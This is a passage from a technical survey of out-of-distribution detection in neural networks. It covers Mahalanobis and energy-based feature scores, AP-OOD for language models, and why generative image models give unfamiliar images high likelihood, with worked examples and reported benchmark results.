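| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| With preprocessing | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| With several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| With both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain distance beat the baseline but not ODIN. Most of the gain came from refinements. Lee and colleagues tuned the settings of these refinements, ε and the layer weights, on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset used in the test. A real user would rarely have such images, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment, tuning on adversarial images instead of OOD images. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share of house numbers detected fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. For the ResNet trained on house numbers, the share of OOD images detected stayed above 94% on all three test sets.

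Lee and colleagues wrote that their detector, tuned this way, still outperforms ODIN tuned on OOD images. In their results, it detected a larger share of OOD inputs than ODIN in 15 of 18 comparisons, and the three exceptions all used house numbers as the OOD inputs. The detector also remained effective when they trained the network on fewer images or gave some of the images random labels, and they reported that it detects adversarial images too.

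Later researchers mostly dropped the weighted sum and kept only the last layer. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021), for example, omits the sum because choosing the weights requires explicit OOD data. The 2018 results are therefore a poor guide to how well the plain distance performs.

### From Gaussian features to a softmax classifier

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian model by a connection with the softmax. Multiplying out the distance gives

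−d_c²(z)/2 = −zᵀS⁻¹z/2 + μ_cᵀS⁻¹z − μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c/2

The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in z. If the classes are equally common, Gaussian densities with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax over linear logits, as in the last layer of an ordinary classifier.

Features with a quite different distribution can also lead to linear logits, so linear logits don't show that the features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues only claim that trained features "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they classified test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance, and this was about as accurate as the network's own softmax. But classification accuracy depends on how the classes compare with each other, so it doesn't test whether the Gaussians give the right density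 far from all the classes, where a detector needs it.

### The energy score

The term that cancels from the class probability also matters for a score that uses only the logits. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposes the free energy, which at temperature 1 is

E(x) = −log Σ_k e^(f_k(x))

with f_k(x) the logit of class k. The detector flags inputs with high energy. The sum is the denominator of the softmax, so the score costs almost nothing to compute.

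The claimed link to the input density starts from the assumption that the logits define a joint density of inputs and classes, p(x, k) = e^(f_k(x))/Z, where Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Summing over the classes gives

p(x) = Σ_k e^(f_k(x)) / Z, and so −E(x) = log p(x) + log Z

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that leaving out log Z doesn't affect detection, because log Z is the same for every input. Under this assumption, ranking inputs by energy is the same as ranking them by density.

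Ordinary training doesn't make the assumption true, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the class probabilities. Adding the same amount h(x) to every logit, where h can be any function of the input, changes the energy by −h(x) but leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Two networks with identical predictions and training loss can therefore rank inputs by energy in opposite orders.

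*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2022) gives an example with Gaussian classes. In the one-dimensional case with centres at −2 and 2, the logits −(x + 2)²/2 and −(x − 2)²/2 and the linear logits −2x − 2 and 2x − 2 both give the right class probabilities. For each class, the two versions of the logit differ by x²/2.

| Input x | Probability of the right-hand class | −E(x), quadratic logits | −E(x), linear logits |
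|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | almost 1 | −32 | 18 |

With the quadratic logits, −E(x) is the log density plus a constant, and x = 10 is by far the least probable of the three points, but with the linear logits it has the highest −E(x). The sum of exponentials of the linear logits isn't proportional to a density, because it grows without limit as x moves outwards, so no finite Z exists.

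According to *CONJNORM* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2024), if the classes are equally common, the energy matches the density only when the integral of e^(f_k) over the features is the same for every class. The paper notes that this may not hold in practice.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that the energy paper shows cross-entropy training helps lower the energy of in-distribution data. This can happen during training, but the loss does not require it. For each training example, the gradients of the loss with respect to the logits sum to zero, so plain gradient descent on the last layer raises some logits and lowers others, leaving their average for a given feature vector unchanged. If that average is close to zero, the energy mainly measures the spread of the logits. This can be useful for detection because unfamiliar images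 often have smaller features, and so a smaller spread of logits, but it isn't an estimate of p(x).

Other researchers' results are consistent with this interpretation. In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) compared the energy score with the maximum softmax probability on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The energy score had the higher AUROC on all four OOD datasets with a ResNet, but with Swin-T, a transformer, its AUROC was lower on all four, by as much as 10 points.

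Morteza and Li's score, GEM, replaces the network's logits with −d_c²(z)/2, so the negative energy equals the log density of the whole Gaussian mixture plus a constant. Lee and colleagues' score uses only the nearest class, so it differs slightly from the log density. In the one-dimensional example, x = 0 and x = 4 are equally far from their nearest centre, but the density at 0 is twice as high because both classes contribute there.

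The difference between the two log scores is at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 4.6 for a hundred. It reaches that maximum only when the input is equally near all the classes. The table gives averages over six OOD datasets. The first number in each pair is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and the second is the AUROC.

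| Score | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51.0% / 90.9% | 80.4% / 75.5% |
| Energy | 33.0% / 91.9% | 73.6% / 79.6% |
| Mahalanobis, nearest class | 37.0% / 93.2% | 57.0% / 82.7% |
| GEM, whole mixture | 37.2% / 93.2% | 57.0% / 82.7% |

Morteza and Li measured only GEM themselves and took the other rows from the energy paper. They emphasise that, on CIFAR-100, the share of OOD inputs accepted is 16.6 percentage points lower with GEM than with energy, but Lee and colleagues' distance already gave almost all of this improvement. The exact mixture density is theoretically neater but makes no practical difference here.

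### Densities without the Gaussian assumption

If the features are not Gaussian, one can estimate their density in other ways. Kernel density estimation places a bump on each training point and needs no assumption about the density's overall shape. The estimate depends heavily on the width of the bumps, because very wide bumps blur the density and very narrow ones give new ID inputs almost no density. In hundreds of dimensions, the training points are so sparse that the estimate becomes unreliable.

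Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, use 5,000 training images to estimate a separate one-dimensional density for each channel of the network. They set the kernel width from the distances between neighbouring training points. A logistic regression, trained to separate in-distribution images from adversarial ones, then combines the channel densities in a weighted sum.

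Their method needs no class labels, so it also works on networks that outline structures in brain scans. They report that it improved on previous methods in almost all their tests. But the score is a weighted sum of one-dimensional densities, not the density of the whole feature vector, so it remains ordinary when each channel has an ordinary value and only the combination is unusual.

Another approach uses the distance r from z to its k-th nearest neighbour among the N training points. A ball of radius r around z contains k of them, a fraction k/N. In d dimensions its volume is V·r^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Dividing the fraction by the volume gives the density estimate

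p(z) ≈ k / (N·V·r^d)

With 1,000 training points in two dimensions, k = 10 and r = 0.1, the estimated density is about 0.32. Everything except r, the distance to the k-th neighbour, is fixed in advance, so a larger r always gives a lower estimate. A nearest-neighbour detector can therefore threshold r directly without computing the density. This is useful in 512 dimensions, where doubling r divides the estimate by 2^512 and its numerical value means very little.

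A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network g trained to map the features onto a standard normal distribution. If q is the density of that distribution, then

p(z) = q(g(z)) · |det(∂g/∂z)|

The determinant corrects for how much g stretches or compresses the space around z. For a single normally distributed feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, g(z) = z/2, and the determinant is 1/2. The density at the mean is then half the standard normal density at 0, which is 0.399, or 0.199.

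Flows fitted to image pixels had performed poorly at OOD detection, and Cook and colleagues fitted them to the features of existing classifiers instead. The results depended heavily on the OOD dataset. For the ResNet trained on ImageNet, the flow did better than the maximum softmax probability on photographs of textures (an AUROC of 98.2% against 80.5%), but worse on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist (81.8% against 88.4%) and on photographs of places (72.5% against 80.5%).

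Training the flow for longer made detection worse. In one example, the AUROC fell from 96.1% after the first pass through the training features to 84.4% after 1,000 passes. The estimated density rose for training, test and OOD features alike, but the gap between test and OOD features shrank. Detection began to decline well before the flow's fit to held-out ID features began to worsen, so a better estimate of the ID density gave a worse detector. Cook and colleagues trained for a single pass in all their main experiments, and acknowledge that the best duration depends on the OOD dataset.

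### Relative Mahalanobis distance

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) investigated why the Gaussian detector often fails on near OOD inputs. The squared distance is a sum of contributions from separate directions in feature space, the eigenvectors of S. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, OOD inputs had clearly larger distances than ID inputs in the 120 directions with the most variance, but similar distances in all the others.

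These other directions still add noise. For Gaussian features, 500 directions contribute 500 to the squared distance on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. A shift of four standard deviations in one informative direction adds only 16, which is hard to see against that variation.

Their correction fits one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the labels, and subtracts the distance d_0² under that Gaussian:

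relative distance = min_c d_c²(z) − d_0²(z)

This is the logarithm of p(z|c)/p_0(z), up to a constant and a factor of −2, where p(z|c) is the density under the best class and p_0(z) is the density under the general background. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two Gaussians are nearly the same and their contributions cancel. In the CIFAR-100 test, the AUROC rose from 75% to 81%.

Cancelling these contributions has a drawback. For example, suppose two equally common classes are centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), each with variance 1 in both directions. The background Gaussian is then centred at (0, 0), with variance 5 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

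| Point | Smallest squared distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), a class centre | 0 | −0.8 |
| (10, 0) | 64 | 44 |
| (2, 10) | 100 | −0.8 |

The point (2, 10) is ten standard deviations from the nearest class centre, (2, 0), but gets the same relative score as that centre because the two points differ only in a direction that doesn't distinguish the classes. A common factor cancels, as p(x) does in Bayes' rule. The relative distance is better for finding new classes that differ from the old ones in the directions that distinguish the old ones from each other, but worse for estimating how rare an input is.

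Ren and colleagues' own results are mixed. The table gives the AUROC for networks they trained from scratch. In the genomics test, the network classifies bacterial DNA, and the OOD inputs come from bacteria that were not in the training data.

| Training data and OOD inputs | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
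| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Genomics | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |

The correction consistently improves on the plain distance, but for images it hardly improves on the baseline. However, the plain distance did better than the relative one on both image tests (94.4% against 93.1%, and 99.9% against 98.8%) when Ren and colleagues used a large pretrained transformer that they had fine-tuned on the ID data. They suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions.

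In the genomics test, the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66% to 53% as the network's accuracy on ID test data rose from 82% to 86%. A more accurate classifier can therefore have features that work less well for this detector.

### Normalising the features

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports similar differences between pretrained networks. On NINCO, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 31.3% of OOD images with one vision transformer and 58.2% with another, although the second was the more accurate classifier.

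They traced the failure to the length of the feature vectors. In a Gaussian with a thousand dimensions, nearly all vectors have about the same length. In the second transformer, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. The spread of the features around each class mean also varied greatly, so a single covariance matrix could not describe all the classes well. In the first transformer, the features behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

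In the badly fitting model, inputs with longer feature vectors received larger distances, whether they were ID or OOD. Many OOD images have short feature vectors, so the detector accepted them. It often accepted images of a single colour for the same reason. Short feature vectors usually help the softmax baseline detect OOD images, but they make this detector more likely to accept them.

The correction divides each feature vector by its length before fitting the means and the covariance, and does the same with every new input. Müller and Hein tested this on 44 ImageNet models, and it consistently improved detection. Their measure of how far the class variances deviate from the shared one fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for the second transformer and stayed at 0.05 for the first.

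Unlike the plain distance, the normalised detector's distance levels off as an input moves far along a ray. The features of a ReLU network keep growing, but their direction converges, so the normalised features approach a fixed point. Whether the detector flags the input then depends on where that point lies relative to the class means.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Müller and Hein measured their method's gains themselves, so tests by other researchers are stronger evidence. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) compared their own detector with several others, including a version of Müller and Hein's method that combines normalised features with the relative distance. Their Vendi Novelty Score measures how much a new input would add to the diversity of a class's features, and weights the classes by their predicted probabilities. The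 table gives the AUROC averaged over the OOD datasets of OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. The ImageNet results are also averaged over three networks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.8% | 78.6% | 81.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.2% | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised features | 91.4% | 81.6% | 86.8% |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 93.1% | 82.3% | 88.5% |

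The lead in the last row is self-reported. The third row is good evidence for the Gaussian approach, since Pasarkar and Dieng had no reason to favour it. The approach beats the baseline by 5 points on ImageNet and by 2 to 3 points on the smaller datasets. The nearest-neighbour detector, which makes the weakest assumptions about the shape of the density, was among the better detectors on CIFAR-10 but fell below the baseline on ImageNet.

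Near OOD inputs remain harder to detect than the averages suggest. On SSB-Hard, the most difficult of the ImageNet tests, the Gaussian detector reached an AUROC of 72.6%, compared with 70.9% for the baseline. When set to accept 95% of the ID images, all twelve detectors in the comparison also accepted at least 76% of the OOD images. The Gaussian detector is also slow when there are many classes and features. On a ResNet with 2,048 features, it took 65 milliseconds per image, while the Vendi Novelty Score took less than one millisecond.

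Other recent variants change the distance itself. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance in response to new inputs. In the paper's own experiments, this raised the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC on four near OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8%. *MahaVar* (2026) starts from normalised features and also uses the variance of the distances to the different classes, on the grounds that the smallest distance alone leaves out useful information. This variance describes how the classes compare at z, information that a class probability also contains.

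### Language models and AP-OOD

A language model that summarises or translates text has no fixed set of classes, and it computes a feature vector for each token (a word or part of a word) rather than one for the whole input. An earlier method averages the token vectors, fits a single Gaussian to the averages from the training texts, and scores a new text by the Mahalanobis distance of its average from that Gaussian. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows with an example how averaging can hide an anomaly. Suppose each ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no density fitted to the averages can distinguish them.

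The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared differences along a set of directions w_j. For each direction, AP-OOD replaces the plain average over a text's tokens with a weighted one, in which token z_s has a weight proportional to e^(β w_jᵀz_s), and compares the result with the same weighted average over the training texts. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the weighted average along w is about 1.93 for an ID text in the example and 0 for an OOD text. If β = 0, the weights are equal, and with as many directions as features the method then reduces to the Mahalanobis distance. Hofmann and colleagues learn the directions from ID texts alone, or from ID texts and some OOD texts when these are available.

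They define OOD inputs as those whose density under the ID distribution falls below a threshold, and they ask only that a score ideally rank inputs in the same order as the density. With the weighted averages, the sum is no longer the distance under a Gaussian fitted to one vector per text, so "density estimate" describes it less accurately than it describes Lee and colleagues' detector.

The table shows results when no OOD texts were used in training. The summariser was trained on BBC news articles, and its OOD texts were articles from other publishers, online posts and chat dialogues. The translator translated English into French, and its OOD texts came from eight sources, including legal and medical documents. The first number in each pair is the share of OOD texts accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID texts, and the second is the AUROC. Both detectors use the vectors that the model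 computes from its input.

| Detector | Summarisation | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis on averaged tokens | 39.7% / 88.4% | 80.5% / 71.0% |
| AP-OOD | 4.7% / 98.9% | 75.3% / 74.8% |

All of these results are self-reported. The largest gain was on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, where the share of OOD texts accepted fell from 92% to 13%. These articles are in the same genre as the training texts, so the gain isn't limited to inputs that obviously differ from the training data.

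On translation, AP-OOD still missed about three quarters of the OOD texts. Using the vectors from the translator's output instead lowered this to 70%. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the output is under the model, missed 77% and did better than the older feature-based detectors applied to the same output. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to the task. A sentence has few good translations, so an uncertain output suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Uncertainty is less informative in summarization, because even a familiar article has many good summaries.

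They also tested AP-OOD on a small general-purpose language model with 160 million parameters. They point out that developers of large models often keep the training data private, and that these models are trained in several phases on different data, so it is unclear what should count as in-distribution.

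## Image models that gave unfamiliar images higher likelihood

The detectors in the previous section estimate the density of a feature vector, which omits information that wasn't useful for the network's original task. A generative model, which learns to produce new examples like its training data, can avoid this loss. Many generative models also compute a density for any image. This density is a direct estimate of p(x|D) and requires no class labels. One might expect it to be low for unfamiliar images.

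In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this expectation and found the opposite. Models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihood to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own test images. ("Likelihood" here means the probability or density that a model gives an image.)

### How a generative model computes log p(x)

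An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, goes through the colour values of an image in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. The log-likelihood of the image is the sum

log p(x) = Σ_d log p(x_d | x_1, …, x_(d−1))

Researchers usually report an image's likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. For example, if an image had only three values and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the image would have probability 1/64, which is 6 bits, or 2 bits per dimension. A model that gave equal probability to all 256 levels of every value would score 8 bits per dimension on any image.

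The normalizing flows that Cook and colleagues fitted to features can also work on pixels. With f as the invertible network and q as the standard normal density, the log-likelihood of an image is

log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, or 3,072 values, and the determinant of an arbitrary 3,072 × 3,072 matrix is expensive to compute. Glow, the flow in the main experiment, gets round this with coupling layers. Each layer copies half of the values unchanged and uses them to compute a scale e^s and a shift t for each value in the other half. The log determinant of the layer is then just the sum of the s values. (Glow also has layers that mix the colour channels, whose determinants are cheap.)

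For example, if an image has two values, (1, 0.5), and the layer computes s = 1 and t = −2 from the second value, the first value becomes e × 1 − 2 = 0.72. The standard normal log densities at 0.72 and 0.5 are −1.18 and −1.04, and the log determinant adds 1, so log p(x) is −1.22.

Training raises the average log p(x) of the training images. Because total probability is fixed at 1, this has to lower the density somewhere else, but the training objective doesn't control where.

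### House numbers under a model of photographs

The table gives average bits per dimension for two Glow models. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Training data | Training images | Test images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

The model's average log-likelihood is 1.075 bits per dimension higher for the house numbers than for CIFAR-10's test images, or about 3,300 bits higher for a whole image. On average, the model gives a house number roughly 10^994 times the density of a photograph like those it was trained on. The entire distribution of house-number likelihoods is shifted upwards, so a few extreme images do not explain the gap.

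Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with PixelCNN and with a variational autoencoder, a generative model that only approximates its likelihood. They also found it with other pairs of datasets, as Glow models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet gave house numbers higher likelihood than images from the dataset they were trained on. But the effect goes only one way, since a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihood than house numbers.

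They then looked for the cause in the two terms that make up the flow's log-likelihood. The term log q(f(x)) was slightly lower for house numbers, roughly as one would hope, but the log determinant was much higher. To test whether the determinant was responsible, they trained a version of Glow without the scaling step, which makes the determinant the same for every image. House numbers still had the higher likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference, and stopping the training early would not have helped, because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout.

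Their own explanation is about variance. Suppose the two datasets have the same average image, which is approximately true here. A second-order approximation around that image gives the difference in expected log-likelihood as

E_OOD[log p(x)] − E_ID[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_OOD − Σ_ID)]

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the average image and the Σ matrices are the covariances of the pixel values. For the Glow without scaling, the relevant curvature is negative whatever the weights are, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood. Summed over the pixels, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. SVHN, in their phrase, "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

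A Gaussian shows that this can happen without any error in the model. Suppose each of the 3,072 values is standard normal for ID images and has half that standard deviation for OOD images. Under the exact ID density, each OOD value then has a log density that is higher by (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375 on average, or 1,152 nats for the whole image. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

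The approximation is crude, since real images can lie far from the average one, but it correctly predicted that shrinking the variance of pixel values would raise likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues did this by moving all pixel values towards middle grey, the likelihood of both datasets rose. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of any they tried, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

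### Typicality

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin. At distance r, the log density is lower by r²/2. A random sample's r² is the sum of 3,072 squared standard normal values, each with a mean of 1, so r² is close to 3,072 and r is close to 55. Samples therefore almost never fall near the origin. Their log density is on average 1,536 nats below the maximum, with a standard deviation of about 39 nats.

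Although the density at half the typical radius is about 10^500 times higher, a shell there contains almost none of the probability because its volume is about 10^925 times smaller. The typical set is the region where nearly all samples fall. On the typicality account, images of house numbers are like the origin in this example, with high density but outside the typical set, so a detector should flag values of log p(x) that are unusually high or low. Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed such a test, which scores a single image by the absolute difference between log p(x) and the average log-likelihood of the training images.

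*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to several statistics at once. Its detector, DoSE, computes the statistics for every training image, fits a kernel density estimate to the values of each one, and scores a new image by adding up the log densities of its values. For Glow, the statistics are log p(x) and the two terms that add up to it, log q(f(x)) and the log determinant. The name comes from physics, where the density of states describes how many configurations of a system have a given energy; here it describes how common a given likelihood is.

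The table gives the AUROC for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality test | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.4% | 87.0% | 97.3% |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 91.4% | 84.8% | 97.6% |
| ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | 79.4% | 75.4% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.0% | 54.8% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10 flipped vertically | 50.5% | 50.1% | 53.3% |

The typicality test does better than low likelihood on house numbers but worse on faces and ImageNet. DoSE avoids this drop partly because it also examines the two components of the log-likelihood, which can both be unusual even when their total is ordinary. If ID images typically have −100 for the first component and 40 for the second, an OOD image with −120 and 60 has the same log-likelihood of −60, and only the separate components distinguish it. DoSE adds up the log densities of its statistics, which treats them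 as independent even though one is the sum of the other two. A variant that models them jointly scored about the same, with 95.5% on house numbers.

None of the methods was good at detecting CIFAR-100 images, which show different objects from the training images but in the same style. A score that fixes the best-known failure can still be nearly useless on near-OOD images.

### Estimation error

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) rejects the typicality account and attributes the high likelihoods to estimation errors in the models. It argues that one would not expect to find a house number among images drawn from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, however many one drew. The true density of house numbers should therefore be zero, and a model that gives them a high density has estimated it badly.

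One of the two main objections to typicality is that no detector could separate the two datasets perfectly if house numbers had positive density under the CIFAR-10 distribution. This is true, but it is a weak objection because the remaining errors can be far too rare for anyone to notice. The normal distributions in the one-dimensional example all overlap, and the density detector still had an AUROC of almost 100% on a third class centred at 10.

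Their better argument uses a long sequence of independent trials, each with a 75% chance of success. Typical sequences contain about 75% successes, so the all-success sequence falls outside the typical set, even though it is the most probable sequence. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-success sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more total probability. If we can flag everything outside the typical set because that set is small and contains nearly all the probability, the new set is at least as good, and with it we would flag the removed sequence instead. Anyone who uses typicality therefore needs a further reason to prefer the original set.

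A model can produce convincing photographs and still give house numbers too high a likelihood. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a million possible ID images, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible OOD images that should have probability zero. Suppose the model moves 1% of the total probability to the OOD images. Each of them now has probability 10⁻⁶, while each ID image has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so every OOD image is more probable than every ID image. Yet the model still generates ID images 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on them is only 0.01 nats below the best possible. With only 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% would be enough. You could not detect an error this small from the quality of the samples or the likelihood on held-out data.

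Some evidence suggests that better solutions exist. Zhang and colleagues added a term to PixelCNN++'s training that lowered the likelihood of OOD images, and found that the likelihood of ID images could stay high. The model could therefore represent such a density, but ordinary training had not found it. However, the added term requires OOD images, and the result does not prove what the true density of a house-number image is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption that the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap.

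### Dependence on coordinates

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes another problem, which would remain even with a perfect density estimate. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how the input is represented. If u = g(x) is an invertible re-coding of x, the density of u is p(x)/|dg/dx|. The re-coding lowers the density where it stretches a region and raises it where it compresses one, even though the inputs are the same.

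Suppose g is the cumulative distribution function of x, which gives the probability of a value no greater than x. Its derivative is p(x), so the density of u is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere. For the one-dimensional example with classes centred at −2 and 2:

| Input x | Density of x | u = g(x) | Density of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 |

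The point x = 10 now has the same density as the centre of a class. A typicality test also fails, because every log density equals the average. A similar construction works in any number of dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that re-coding the inputs can give them almost any densities, including ones that completely reverse the original ranking.

Pixel values result partly from choices that have nothing to do with detection, such as a camera's response to light or the method of shrinking an image to 32 × 32. Le Lan and Dinh illustrate this with ordinary colour values. They generate pixels that are nearly all shades of black, with about one in a thousand white. The black pixels spread over a region of colour space 1,000 times larger than the white ones, so black and white have the same density. A third group, of one particular dark grey, makes up one pixel in 10,000. A perfect density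 detector would flag the grey pixels, although a viewer would hardly notice them and would see the white ones stand out.

Zhang and colleagues reply that an impossible input has zero density in any coordinates, so re-coding the data cannot make it look likely. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues are right, but their point offers little help with real models, because a flow like Glow gives every image a positive density.

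The ratio of two densities does not have this problem, because re-coding divides both by the same |dg/dx|, which cancels. For example, the ratio of p(x) to a flat density of 0.025 between −20 and 20 is 10⁻¹³ at x = 10. It stays the same after the re-coding because the flat density there rises to 10¹³.

### Why the best test needs an alternative

Hypothesis testing theory also gives a reason to use a ratio. Let p_in be the density of ID inputs and p_out the density of OOD inputs. Flagging a small region around x adds false alarms in proportion to p_in(x) and catches OOD inputs in proportion to p_out(x). For a fixed false alarm rate, flagging the regions where p_out(x)/p_in(x) is largest therefore catches the largest possible share of inputs from p_out, a result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

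In the one-dimensional example with a 5% false-positive rate, the best test for a third class centred at 10 with standard deviation 1 flags only inputs above 3.28, so it would accept even x = −10,000. For a narrow class centred at 0 with standard deviation 0.1, the best test flags inputs between −0.43 and 0.43 and catches nearly every member of the class. The density detector missed them all at the same false-positive rate. p(x|D) cannot determine the best test, because it is the same in both cases while the best tests flag completely different inputs.

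Thresholding p(x|D) alone is the best test only if p_out is flat, as Smyth assumed for unknown faults in the antenna. A density that is flat in one set of coordinates may not be flat in another, so choosing the coordinates means making an assumption about what OOD inputs look like, and pixel values are not an obviously good choice.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that for practically any score, there are alternative distributions against which the detector does no better than guessing, even when it uses the exact p_in. For example, if p_in is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, flipping the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs produces such an alternative. All the samples now lie in two of the four quadrants, but each has the same density under p_in as before, so a density detector has an AUROC of 50%.

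They also used the lemma to show that a wrong model can detect OOD inputs better than the right one. A model whose density is proportional to p_in/p_out doesn't match the ID distribution, but ranking inputs by that density separates ID from OOD data as well as any test can. To test this, they treated one trained Glow as the true distribution and briefly trained a second Glow on its samples. The second fitted the samples less well than the first (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but separated them better from celebrity faces (an AUROC of 98% against 96%).

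### Likelihood ratios and complexity correction

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made the alternative that a likelihood ratio needs without using OOD data, by damaging the training data. They worked mainly on bacterial DNA and introduced a test in which the OOD sequences come from bacteria discovered after those in the training data. On this test, the likelihood of an autoregressive model had an AUROC of only 62.6%. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies widely between bacteria and doesn't reliably identify the familiar ones.

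The remedy is a second model with the same architecture, trained on copies of the sequences with some of the letters, typically 10–20%, replaced at random. The substitutions destroy specific patterns but preserve much of the general composition. The score is log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p₀ is this background model.

Suppose the general composition of an ID sequence contributes −100 to its log-likelihood and its specific patterns contribute −20, for a total of −120. An OOD sequence gets −60 and −50, so its total of −110 is higher. If the background model assigns the same composition values but gives −50 to the patterns in both sequences, its totals are −150 and −110. Subtracting these from the original totals gives scores of 30 for the ID sequence and 0 for the OOD one. The relative Mahalanobis distance later applied the same kind of subtraction to features.

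Ren and colleagues report large improvements on both DNA and images. Their image models were autoregressive, but the method did badly when other researchers tried it with flows. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 6.4%, the same as for the plain likelihood. The method assumes that the likelihood splits into a background part and a specific part, so they suggest that a different kind of model might suit it better.

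Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, based their alternative on image compression. They noticed that simple images had high likelihoods regardless of content. To check this, they averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks. The likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose steadily as the images became simpler. Across a range of datasets, likelihood and compressed file size had a correlation below −0.9, so file size alone would have detected OOD images about as well as the model's likelihood.

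Their score subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the model's negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

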